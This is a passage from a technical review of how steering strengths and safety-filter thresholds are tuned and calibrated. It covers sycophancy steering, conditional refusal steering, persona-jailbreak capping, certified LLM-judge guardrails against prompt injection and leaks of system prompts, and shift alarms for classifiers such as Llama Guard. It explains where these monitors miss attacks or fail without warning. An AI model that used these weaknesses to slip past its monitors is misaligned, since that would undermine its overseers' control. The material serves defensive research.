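Wu and colleagues tested no strengths between 0.5 and 0.7, the range over which Gemma 3 4B went from 0% to 95%. They estimate that the larger models cross 50% at strengths between 0.50 and 0.61, but warn that these estimates are interpolated from a coarse grid. Testing more strengths in that range would have been worth the computation, and would have added little to the winner's curse, because neighbouring strengths, like neighbouring thresholds, tend to have similar chance errors.

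Even with a fine grid, an engineer can draw the wrong conclusion by looking only at the average over prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same slopes as the first but starting logits of −1, 1 and 2. Token C is already the most likely, so the probability-weighted average slope starts at 1.67 and token B's probability falls from the beginning.

| Strength | Token B, first prompt | Token B, second prompt | Average |
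|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 42% | 12% | 27% |
| 1.5 | 45% | 8% | 26% |

The average barely moves, although steering has a large effect on both prompts. With more prompts of the first kind, the average would rise, and the declines would be just as easy to overlook. Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect on real prompts.

The effect of steering also peaks at different strengths for different prompts and vectors, so a single strength may not suit all of them. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that a single strength produced gibberish for some features and steered too weakly for others. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* predicts that the peak for a given token moves with the prompt, and suggests adapting the strength to each prompt. An engineer who must use a single strength can at least plot the response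 of individual prompts and count how many get worse at that strength.

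## Do tuned intervention strengths carry over to new questions, tasks and models?

A tuned intervention strength often keeps part of its effect on new questions, but few studies have checked whether it is still the best strength for them. The best strength can change with the prompts, the model and where engineers add the steering vector. On some inputs, steering has the opposite of its intended effect at every strength.

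### A truthfulness setting chosen on 81 questions

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) developed *Inference-Time Intervention* to make answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They first tried it on LLaMA-7B, which is now obsolete, but it is still a useful example because they published a sweep over strengths and then tried the chosen setting on other question sets.

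Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, small units that gather information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the K heads with the most accurate probes and found, for each, the direction θ from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. At every token the model writes, the method changes the head's activation x to

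x + ασθ

where θ has length 1 and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. A strength of α = 15 is therefore a push of 15 standard deviations.

Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions to find the directions and another 5% to compare settings for the number of heads (K) and the intervention strength (α). The two sets totaled 81 questions, so each comparison used only about 40, although they averaged over five random seeds. They scored each setting by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model can be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". The score rose and then fell as the intervention got stronger. They chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 after looking at several measures.

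The best strength depended on the rest of the set-up. It was 20 instead of 15 when half the benchmark was available for finding directions. It was 15 for a different kind of direction, taken from the probes' weights, and 5 when the researchers steered every head.

The table shows results for LLaMA-7B and for Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built from it. The researchers found new directions for each chat model. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share gives the informative share.

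| Model | Truthful | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

Truthfulness rose by a similar amount in Alpaca and Vicuna, but Vicuna lost nine points of informativeness, while Alpaca lost less than two. Someone who tuned the trade-off on Alpaca would have underestimated how much informativeness Vicuna would lose.

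The two chat models were tested on each half of TruthfulQA using directions found on the other half, but the test questions apparently still included the 81 used in the sweep. Those 81 make up a tenth of the benchmark and helped set only two numbers, so they probably inflated the results very little.

### The same setting on other question sets

Li and colleagues then applied the directions and settings from TruthfulQA, unchanged, to three other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects).

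The gains are evidence that steering transfers, but they provide little evidence about whether the tuned strength suits the new benchmarks. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model only had to give the correct answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4. Guessing would score 50%, so on Natural Questions steering moved the model from slightly below chance to slightly above it. The model did not write its own answers, so the test could not show whether steering made it evasive, which was the main drawback of strong steering on TruthfulQA. The researchers also tried no other strengths on these benchmarks, so a weaker or stronger one might have done better.

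*Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later improved on the TruthfulQA results, mainly by changing the data used to find the directions. It cut each training answer off at a random point and recorded the activations there, instead of always at the end. It also combined several directions per head. LLaMA-7B's combined score rose from 29.6% to 50.2%, compared with 42.1% for the paper's reproduction of Inference-Time Intervention. Random cutting alone raised the score to 49.7%, and extra directions alone raised it to 36.7%. Recording activations only at the end of finished answers creates a mismatch between tuning and use, because the intervention acts while the answer is still incomplete.

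Comparing gains between the two studies is risky because the unsteered Alpaca scored 32.5% in the first and 40.7% in the second, on the same benchmark and by the same measure.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average but backfire on some inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined individual inputs from 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or its attitudes to AI safety. Each item offers two answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the gap between the two answers' logits. They defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to these gaps against strength, so a negative slope means positive steering pushes the model away from the behaviour.

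Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. Choosing a better strength can't fix this. Suppose 60% of inputs have a slope of 2 and 40% have a slope of −1. The average slope is 0.8, so the vector looks useful, but doubling the strength doubles both the average gain and the harm to the 40%.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. In some datasets the vector worked better when the intended answer was labelled A, in others when it was labelled B, and the choice between "Yes" and "No" mattered too. This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors. Much of the variation in many datasets remained unexplained.

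They also tested vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts tended to remain so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, the effects shrank on average, especially for Qwen. The rank correlation does not capture this because it compares only the order of the datasets, and would be 1 even if every effect had shrunk by half. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem for operators, who usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model does not show by itself.

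Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts. Success on one model is therefore a reasonable clue to which behaviours to try on another, but not to which strength to use. These results come from two older models and multiple-choice answers, so they don't show how often steering backfires in free text.

### Warning signs in the training activations

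Engineers could save effort if they could spot an unreliable vector before testing it. Braun (2025) looked for signs of unreliability in the activations of Llama-2-7b-Chat on 36 of the same datasets, in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A steering vector is an average of many differences, each between the activations for two answers to one question. Braun found that steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the vector.

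When the differences agree only slightly, their average resembles each of them weakly, and an intervention along it may work badly on some inputs. Agreement can be measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose there are many differences, each of length 1, and every pair has a cosine similarity of c. Their average then has a length of about √c, and its cosine similarity with each difference is also about √c. If c is 0.04, both are only about 0.2.

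Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewriting the training prompts is therefore unlikely to make these behaviours much easier to steer. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. The evidence is a pattern across datasets in one model, and other explanations are possible. For example, the right strength may vary between inputs, and most of the tests used a fixed strength of 1.

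### Locking the strength before the test

The sycophancy study described earlier, *Playing Devil's Advocate*, is an example of more careful tuning. It ran Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 questions in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Each question appeared in both answer orders because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time.

The researchers compared a targeted vector, built from labelled examples of sycophancy, with ready-made vectors for roles such as a skeptic or a judge. For each vector, they chose the strength that moved the model furthest in the expected direction, beyond the average effect of ten random vectors of the same size. They locked the strengths for the three critical roles at 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen. The targeted vector points towards sycophancy, so its strengths were negative, at −2,000 on Gemma and −200 on Qwen.

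The table shows the change in score and rate on the test questions. The score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. The rate is the share of answers that agree with the user, which started at 59.7% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen.

| Vector | Gemma, score | Gemma, rate | Qwen, score | Qwen, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted at sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
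| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

The locked strengths worked on the test questions, but the comparison between vectors depends on the measure. By score, the three roles achieved on average 68% of the targeted vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen, the figures the study highlights. By rate, they achieved 103% on Gemma and 62% on Qwen. The Judge vector, for example, made Qwen much less confident in its agreeing answers without changing many of them. The researchers tuned the strengths on the score, which didn't guarantee a similar effect on the rate.

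On Gemma, the random control vectors barely moved the score, and the critical roles were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, the random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by amounts that varied greatly, and the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. Part of the roles' effect on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

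A tuning rule that ignores text quality can select a strength that makes the output unusable. For another vector, which represents a pacifist role on Qwen, the rule selected a strength of 500, at which the model repeated the same phrase over and over. The researchers flagged this result and left it out of the main comparison.

As noted earlier, 12–15% of the test questions under each random seed also appeared in another seed's tuning half. Nobody has measured the effect of this overlap, but it is probably small because so few questions are involved. More importantly, if each seed split the same 300 questions into two halves, any question that no other seed used for tuning was a test question under every seed. At least 85% of the questions in each test set were then the same, so agreement across the three seeds is close to agreement among three runs of the same test.

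The study didn't test its intervention strengths on another sycophancy benchmark, nor did it test them systematically on free-form answers. It checked Qwen on 16 true and false factual claims, and the Skeptic and Judge vectors left all 16 answers correct. With so few claims, a 5% error rate could easily go unnoticed.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on many concepts, also separates tuning from testing. For each concept, it chooses the strength, which it calls the steering factor, on half of the instructions and scores the method on the other half, which removes the winner's curse from the reported score. But both halves contain the same kind of instruction, and each concept gets its own strength, so the score doesn't show how well one strength would work for all concepts or for a different kind of request.

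### When the tuning set is too small to choose

Separating tuning data from test data helps little if the tuning set is tiny. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small language model, with 3 million parameters, to solve a puzzle by combining up to six numbers to reach a target. The model can go back when an approach fails, and it solved 71% of puzzles. Probes on its activations predicted whether it would succeed, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of an attempt, so the researchers tried steering the model along the directions that indicate success.

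They compared strengths on 16 validation puzzles, then tested the chosen settings on 256 or 512 others. In the tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers. One setting corrected 5 answers but spoiled 4 that had been correct, and another corrected 5 and spoiled 3. Steering all 22 available heads with the probes' directions corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

Sixteen puzzles are too few to detect effects of this size. If a strength corrects 5 answers in 256, there is a 73% chance that it corrects none in a sample of 16, so the choice between strengths is mostly luck. The larger tests give a fair measure of the strengths the researchers chose, but they don't rule out a better one.

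Even a test on 256 puzzles could miss an improvement of 2 percentage points, or about five puzzles. Only puzzles whose outcome changes can show whether steering helps, and under a common statistical test at least six must change, all in the same direction, for the result to be significant. The conclusion that steering gave no consistent benefit rests more on the pattern across many methods, positions and strengths than on any one test. Larger strengths changed more outcomes, but some got better and others worse, much as Tan and colleagues had found with single inputs.

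### What a coefficient means on another model

The strengths for Gemma and Qwen in *Playing Devil's Advocate* differ tenfold because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layer the researchers steered. As a control in the factual test, they ran a random vector on Qwen at 2,000, a default carried over unadjusted from Gemma. Qwen responded to all 16 claims with repetitive text instead of an answer.

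The usual remedy is to express the strength as a fraction of the activation's length. If Gemma's activations are ten times as long as Qwen's, a strength of 2,000 on Gemma is equivalent by this measure to 200 on Qwen, for vectors of equal length. This gives an engineer a sensible range to search on a new model, but not the best value within that range.

Models differ in how strongly they react to an intervention of the same relative size. At the adjusted strengths, random vectors moved Qwen's score about five times as much as Gemma's. Some of that gap may come from a poor adjustment, because the researchers set the factor of ten by hand after seeing where each model broke down. The right sign can also differ between models. Vectors for a scientist and a contrarian reduced sycophancy on Gemma at a strength of 2,000, but on Qwen they did so at −100 and −200. Rescaling by length doesn't change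 the sign, so carrying over the Gemma setting would have steered Qwen the wrong way.

The unit used to measure strength also affects how a setting carries over between models. Inference-Time Intervention measures strength in standard deviations along the steering direction instead of as a share of the activation's length. Suppose activations have a length of 100 in two models, but their standard deviation along the steering direction is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. A push of five standard deviations is 5% of the activation's length in the first model and 20% in the second. Both units describe only the activations at the steered layer, so neither accounts for how later layers respond.

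The total strength of an intervention also depends on how many heads it changes. Pushing each of K heads by the same amount β gives a combined push of length β√K, so going from 4 heads to 22 more than doubles it. Nwadike and colleagues tested both a fixed strength per head and a fixed total strength, and neither gave a consistent benefit.

Scaling every vector to length 1 makes strengths easier to compare but discards the information in the original lengths. If a vector is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of example, and it keeps its original length, a strength of 1 moves an activation by exactly that difference. But the size of the difference varies between behaviours, so a strength of 1 can be a weak intervention for one behaviour and a very strong one for another.

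### Interventions with a threshold of their own

Some newer methods steer a model only when steering appears to be needed. This can leave ordinary inputs unaffected, but engineers must also tune the threshold that triggers steering.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a method that adds a steering vector only when a prompt's activations match a stored pattern, such as that of harmful requests, closely enough to pass a threshold. The pattern, the threshold and the layer to check must be chosen on tuning data, as well as the strength. The check is a classifier, so its errors affect which prompts the model refuses. Suppose that steering makes the model refuse 90% of the prompts it is applied to, that the model otherwise refuses nothing, and that the check has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. The model then refuses 72% of harmful prompts and 0.9% of benign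 ones. If the FPR rises to 10% on new data, the model refuses 9% of benign prompts, even though the strength still works as intended.

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) decides whether to steer while the model is writing. A classifier monitors the activations, and if it detects a problem, the method deletes the last few tokens and has the model write them again with steering. The classifier's output also determines how strong the steering is. Engineers need labelled answers to train the classifier, and they must choose its threshold and how many tokens to delete. The paper tests the method on TruthfulQA and six multiple-choice datasets. Unless the same threshold was used for all of them, gains on several datasets are not evidence that a threshold transfers.

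Activation capping sets a limit instead of a fixed push. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, use a direction that separates a model's normal assistant character from other roles it can play. If an activation falls too low along this direction, capping raises it to a floor τ and otherwise leaves it alone. For a direction v of length 1, this means

h + max(0, τ − h·v) v

where h·v is the activation's position along the direction. The strength thus adapts to each activation, and the main quantity to estimate is the floor, which the researchers set at a percentile of positions recorded on reference data.

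A percentile is easy to estimate from plenty of text, but it describes only that text. Suppose positions are normally distributed and the floor is the 25th percentile, so capping changes a quarter of the reference activations. If positions on new text are one standard deviation lower, capping changes 63% of them, and if they are one standard deviation higher, 5%. More frequent capping is desirable if the model is abandoning its assistant character, but not if a user has asked for a short story. Lu and colleagues tested capping on conversations that tend to draw the model out of character and on jailbreaks that assign it another persona. More capping should help in both cases, so an operator would also want to measure how often it alters harmless role-play.

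Another option is to calculate a separate strength for each input. Suppose the gap between two answers' logits is m without steering and changes by s for each unit of strength. To reach a target gap t, the method needs

α = (t − m) / s

One run of the unsteered model gives m, but the slope s is harder to obtain. If engineers use the average slope from the tuning data, the method pushes hardest on the inputs furthest from the target, including those that respond backwards. In the earlier example, with slopes of 2 and −1 and an average of 0.8, raising the gap by 2 requires a strength of 2.5. The gap then rises by 5 on 60% of the inputs and falls by 2.5 on the rest. Running each input again at a small strength would estimate its own slope and show which inputs respond backwards. This would take extra computation and work only as long as the response stays close to a straight line.

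## Which methods can keep an error rate at its target?

Several statistical methods use a calibration set, examples kept apart from training, to choose a threshold or intervention strength that keeps an error rate at its target on new data. They rely on different assumptions about the new data, and each fails when its assumptions are wrong. Methods that only rescale the scores need the fewest assumptions, but they give no guarantee about the error rate.

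### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling turns a raw score s into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

Platt scaling converts a classifier's score s into a probability, sigmoid(as + b), where engineers fit a and b to labelled examples. As long as a is positive, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, and a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate flags the same prompts before and after rescaling. Platt scaling matters when engineers choose the cutoff based on how harmful each kind of error is.

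Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, T. It divides each logit, here the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), by T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.1 becomes 0.25. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of zero and stays at 0.5, so decisions at that cutoff never change. Decisions at other cutoffs can change; with T = 2, a cutoff of 0.1 on the rescaled probabilities is equivalent to about 0.012 on the original ones. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that this very simple method was often the most effective way to correct poorly calibrated neural networks.

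A change in prevalence adds the same amount to every logit. Platt scaling can correct for this if engineers refit its intercept, b, on new labelled data, but temperature scaling can't, because it leaves a logit of zero unchanged.

Either method can be wrong on data that differ from the calibration set. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, benign prompts had a mean of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3. If both are equally common, the correct logit is 3s − 4.5, and a prompt that scores 2 has an 82% chance of being harmful. If both means rise by 1, the correct logit becomes 3s − 7.5 and the chance falls to 18%, but the old formula still gives 82%.

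*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty under many such shifts. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the comparison showed that rescaling after training fell short, while ensembles of several networks stayed better calibrated. Rescaling also falls short on newer models. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clean satellite images left calibration error on degraded ones essentially unchanged. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that rescaling could worsen the calibration of image classifiers under severe shifts.

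### Conformal thresholds

Split conformal prediction adds a guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it for predictions of any kind. For a filter with a cap on its FPR, the method has four steps:

1. Choose the target α and collect n benign prompts that played no part in training.
2. Score the prompts and sort the scores.
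3. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down to get k.
4. Place the cutoff at the k-th highest score and flag new prompts that score above it.

With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, k is 10. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration prompts and the new benign prompt were equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this assumption. Under exchangeability, the new prompt is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so the probability that it scores above the tenth-highest calibration prompt is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

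The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's quality. Random scores would also meet the target, but the filter would catch only about 1% of attacks. With fewer than 99 benign prompts, k is zero, and the only way to guarantee a 1% FPR is to flag nothing.

This rule gives the same cutoff as the simple one earlier, and the realised FPR follows the same Beta distribution. The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn. With a single set of 1,000 prompts, the true FPR has a 46% chance of being above 1%.

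An engineer who wants a guarantee for their particular sample needs a stricter cutoff. The probability that the true FPR at the k-th highest score exceeds α equals the probability that a binomial count with n trials and success rate α is below k. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, that probability is 12.9% for k = 7 and 6.6% for k = 6, so a cutoff at the sixth-highest score keeps the FPR within 1% with more than 90% confidence. In the earlier example, where TPR rose from 50% to 80% as FPR rose from 0.5% to 2%, the stricter cutoff would lower TPR by about eight points.

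The guarantee also holds only on average across kinds of prompt, so a filter can meet a 1% target overall while flagging 5.5% of harmless security questions. Calibrating separately for each group, as Janga and Zhan did for text length, fixes this if every group has enough benign examples.

### Errors that come in degrees

Conformal risk control extends the idea to errors that are more than a simple hit or miss. Suppose the loss for a conversation is the share of its harmful messages that a filter misses. The method picks the highest threshold at which

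(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the next conversation. With 500 conversations and a target of 5%, the total loss can be at most 24.05, or 4.8% on average. The expected loss on a new conversation is then at most 5%, again averaged over calibration sets.

In its standard form, the method needs a monotone loss, meaning one that never increases as the setting moves in one direction. Thresholds meet this requirement because lowering a filter's threshold never increases the share of messages it misses. Steering strengths often don't, because errors can fall and then rise as the strength increases. A search that stops at the first acceptable strength could then stop where the measured error is low only by chance, and the proof no longer applies.

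### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for monotone losses by treating the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. An engineer fixes a list of settings in advance, then tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its true error rate is above the target. The engineer may use any setting for which the calibration data give strong enough evidence to reject this hypothesis.

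Suppose an engineer tests ten intervention strengths on 500 calibration prompts. An answer counts as bad if it still shows the unwanted behaviour or makes no sense. The target is at most 5% bad answers, and the engineer accepts a 10% chance of approving any strength that misses this target. Each strength's p-value is the chance of seeing as few bad answers as it produced, or fewer, if its true rate were exactly 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 10% by the ten strengths, so each strength needs a p-value of at most 1% to be approved.

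| Strength | Bad answers out of 500 | Measured rate | p-value | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 18.0% | over 50% | no |
| 2 | 48 | 9.6% | over 50% | no |
| 3 | 27 | 5.4% | over 50% | no |
| 4 | 14 | 2.8% | 1.08% | no |
| 5 | 9 | 1.8% | 0.02% | yes |
| 6 | 12 | 2.4% | 0.26% | yes |
| 7 | 16 | 3.2% | 3.4% | no |
| 8 | 11 | 2.2% | 0.11% | yes |
| 9 | 30 | 6.0% | over 50% | no |
| 10 | 85 | 17.0% | over 50% | no |

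A strength passes if it produces at most 13 bad answers, or 2.6%. The general formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend, which also covers errors that come in degrees, would allow only 12. Each strength whose true rate is above 5% has at most a 1% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of them passes is at most 10%. The rise in errors at strength 7 and the fall at 8 don't matter, because no test depends on the results at neighbouring strengths.

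The engineer can now choose any of the strengths 5, 6 and 8, for instance the one that gives the most fluent answers on the same 500 prompts. The guarantee covers all the approved strengths at once, so it still holds after this choice. But it doesn't cover a strength of 5.5, which was not on the list.

The drawback is that good settings often fail the test. A strength with a true error rate of 2% passes 87% of the time, but one with a rate of 3% passes only 36%, although both rates are well within the target. If only one strength were tested, it could give up to 18 bad answers and still pass.

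Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction for ten tests. The engineer picks an order before looking at the calibration data, tests each strength at the full 10% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure would approve the first five strengths in the order 5, 6, 4, 7, 8, 3 and stop at 3. If it started at strength 1 and worked upwards, it would stop at once and approve nothing. A separate pilot sample is a sensible way to find a good order when an effect rises and falls.

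The list can also contain combinations of settings, and the tests can limit several error rates at once. This suits conditional steering, where an engineer must choose both the steering strength and the threshold that triggers steering. But five thresholds and ten strengths make 50 combinations, and with a Bonferroni correction each needs a p-value of at most 0.2%.

### Certified instructions for a filter

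Some filters have no threshold to set. If a general language model outputs only "block" or "allow", the operator's main control is the wording of the model's instructions. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) treats each wording as a setting to certify. The goal is to let through as many benign inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target.

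The paper's simpler procedure, CPS, uses an existing optimiser to generate 20 instructions from training data. It then applies Learn Then Test with a Bonferroni correction on separate certification data and keeps the certified instruction that passes the most benign inputs. CPS fails if none of the 20 instructions is good enough.

In each of CRISP's 20 rounds, a language model can rewrite one certified instruction to block fewer benign inputs, and one uncertified instruction to miss fewer attacks. CRISP shows the model examples only from the training data. But it uses the certification results to choose which instructions to rewrite, so repeated testing could overfit the certification set.

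To prevent this, Jawad and colleagues use Guess-and-Check, a later version of the reusable holdout that compares upper limits on the miss rate. If the limit from the training data is above the target, the instruction fails and the certification data are not used. Otherwise, the search receives the training limit if it is higher than the limit from the certification data, and a rounded certification result if it isn't. Each rounded result uses up part of a fixed budget, and the search ends early if the budget runs out.

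The researchers tested both procedures on two sets of prompt injections, BIPIA and deepset, and on two sets of chatbot answers, some of which leaked system prompts or private information. They allowed a 10% chance of error. The table shows test results for the prompt injections with GPT-5.4-mini as the filter. ProTeGi, GEPA and MIPROv2 are optimisers that are designed for high average accuracy and provide no certificate.

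| Instructions | BIPIA: attacks missed | BIPIA: benign passed | deepset: attacks missed | deepset: benign passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 38% | 93% | 35% | 97% |
| ProTeGi | 15% | 78% | 11% | 99% |
| GEPA | 40% | 95% | 15% | 100% |
| MIPROv2 | 21% | 88% | 24% | 99% |
| CRISP, 10% target | 1% | 78% | 4% | 94% |
| CRISP, 20% target | 14% | 85% | 5% | 99% |
| CRISP, 30% target | 18% | 89% | 9% | 100% |

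Every certified instruction met its target on the test data. CRISP found a certified instruction for all 12 combinations of filter model, injection dataset and target, while CPS failed to find one for four of them. Small samples explain some of these failures. The certification data for deepset contain only 149 attacks, so with 20 candidates and a 10% target, an instruction can miss at most five attacks (3.4%) and still be certified.

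The certificates held, but there is less evidence that CRISP offers a better trade-off than ordinary optimisers. Those optimisers never received a target, so a high miss rate doesn't mean they failed at their own task. The deepset test has only 55 attacks, so the gap between 5% and 11% is about three attacks. On leaked system prompts, ProTeGi, which has no certificate, missed 15% of leaks and passed 78% of harmless answers, while CPS missed 21% and passed the same share.

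Jawad and colleagues also repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits. With a target miss rate of 20%, CRISP certified an instruction in 49 of them, and all 49 met the target on test data. The average miss rate was only 9%, so the procedure is cautious and probably blocks more benign inputs than the target requires. The splits all came from the same pool of examples, so they don't show how well a certificate would hold on new kinds of attack.

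### Reweighting the calibration set

If the mix of inputs has changed, an engineer can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data. The weight of an input x is its density ratio:

w(x) = frequency of x in the new data / frequency of x in the old data

The earlier filter flagged 0.5% of everyday questions and 5.5% of security questions. If security questions grow from 10% to 50% of benign traffic, the engineer can give each security question in the calibration set a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each everyday question a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted FPR is then 3%, which is correct for the new traffic, and the engineer can raise the cutoff until it returns to 1%.

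Weighted conformal prediction uses these weights to set the cutoff. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), reweighting works only if the correct label for a given input has not changed and the calibration set covers every kind of input in the new data.

Unequal weights also make the sample less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example, the 1,000 calibration prompts have an effective sample size of only about 360. Engineers also rarely know the weights, so they usually estimate them by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

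### An alarm and a reweighting step on four safety filters

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an alarm for shifts in the data and, separately, the reweighting step that would follow it. The classifiers were Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller ones, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or attacks with computer-optimised endings.

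The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible cutoff, it finds the share of scores in each group at or below that cutoff, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. It needs no labels. Leong set the alarm level using 50 streams without a shift.

In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm went off after the shift and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. All the shifted streams eventually triggered the alarm, so the other runs failed because of false alarms. The delay depended on the filter and the type of shift. For Llama Guard, it averaged 28 prompts for the optimised attacks and 94 for requests in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore.

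The change in these streams was easy to detect because they went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only some of the later prompts came from the new source, the alarm detected the change in 80% of runs only when that source supplied at least 20% of them. An alarm also shows only that scores have changed, not that the filter's error rates have worsened.

Ordinary variety in harmless traffic caused false alarms too. When Leong mixed general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the DeBERTa monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on representative traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%.

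The reweighting step failed without warning for three of the four filters. It used a classifier to separate old prompts from new ones based on each filter's embeddings, which represent a prompt as a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers and only 300 calibration prompts, the classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum that Leong had set. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, but the method still produced a threshold.

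The failure was visible in the effective sample size, which was 300 out of 300. After a real shift, a value that high means the weights have done nothing, although it would normally be a good sign. In a check on Text-Moderation, Leong split data from a single source at random. The separating classifier was right on 94% of its training examples, but its AUC on held-out examples was only 0.53. Engineers can run the same held-out check before they trust the weights.

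Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers stopped the weights from collapsing for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on jailbreaks, the only shift on which Leong tested this remedy. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that the true label is among the labels the method allows for 90% of inputs. Compression raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5%. ShieldGemma's coverage was 69.0% without weights, 76.5% with the collapsed weights and 89.5% with compression. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both filters.

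Coverage can rise without the filters making better decisions, because the method can allow both "safe" and "unsafe" for a prompt, which always counts as covered but leaves the prompt unclassified. Leong didn't measure how often this happened. The calibration prompts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the experiment didn't meet the conditions under which reweighting should work.

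### Adjusting the threshold as results arrive

Online methods make no assumption about how the data change, but they need feedback. Leong points to work by Gibbs and Candès (2021), who extended conformal prediction to streams without exchangeability. A simple version for a filter updates the threshold τ after each benign prompt:

new τ = old τ + η × (error − α)

Here error is 1 if the filter flagged the prompt and 0 if it did not, and η is the step size. With a target of 1% and η = 0.05, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and each correct pass lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold is stable only if false alarms make up 1% of benign prompts.

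Summing the updates over T prompts shows that the average FPR differs from α by exactly the threshold's net change divided by ηT. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this change can't exceed 1 + η, because once the threshold leaves that range, the filter flags everything or nothing and the next update moves the threshold back. After 10,000 benign prompts, the average FPR must therefore be between 0.79% and 1.21%, whatever the prompts were.

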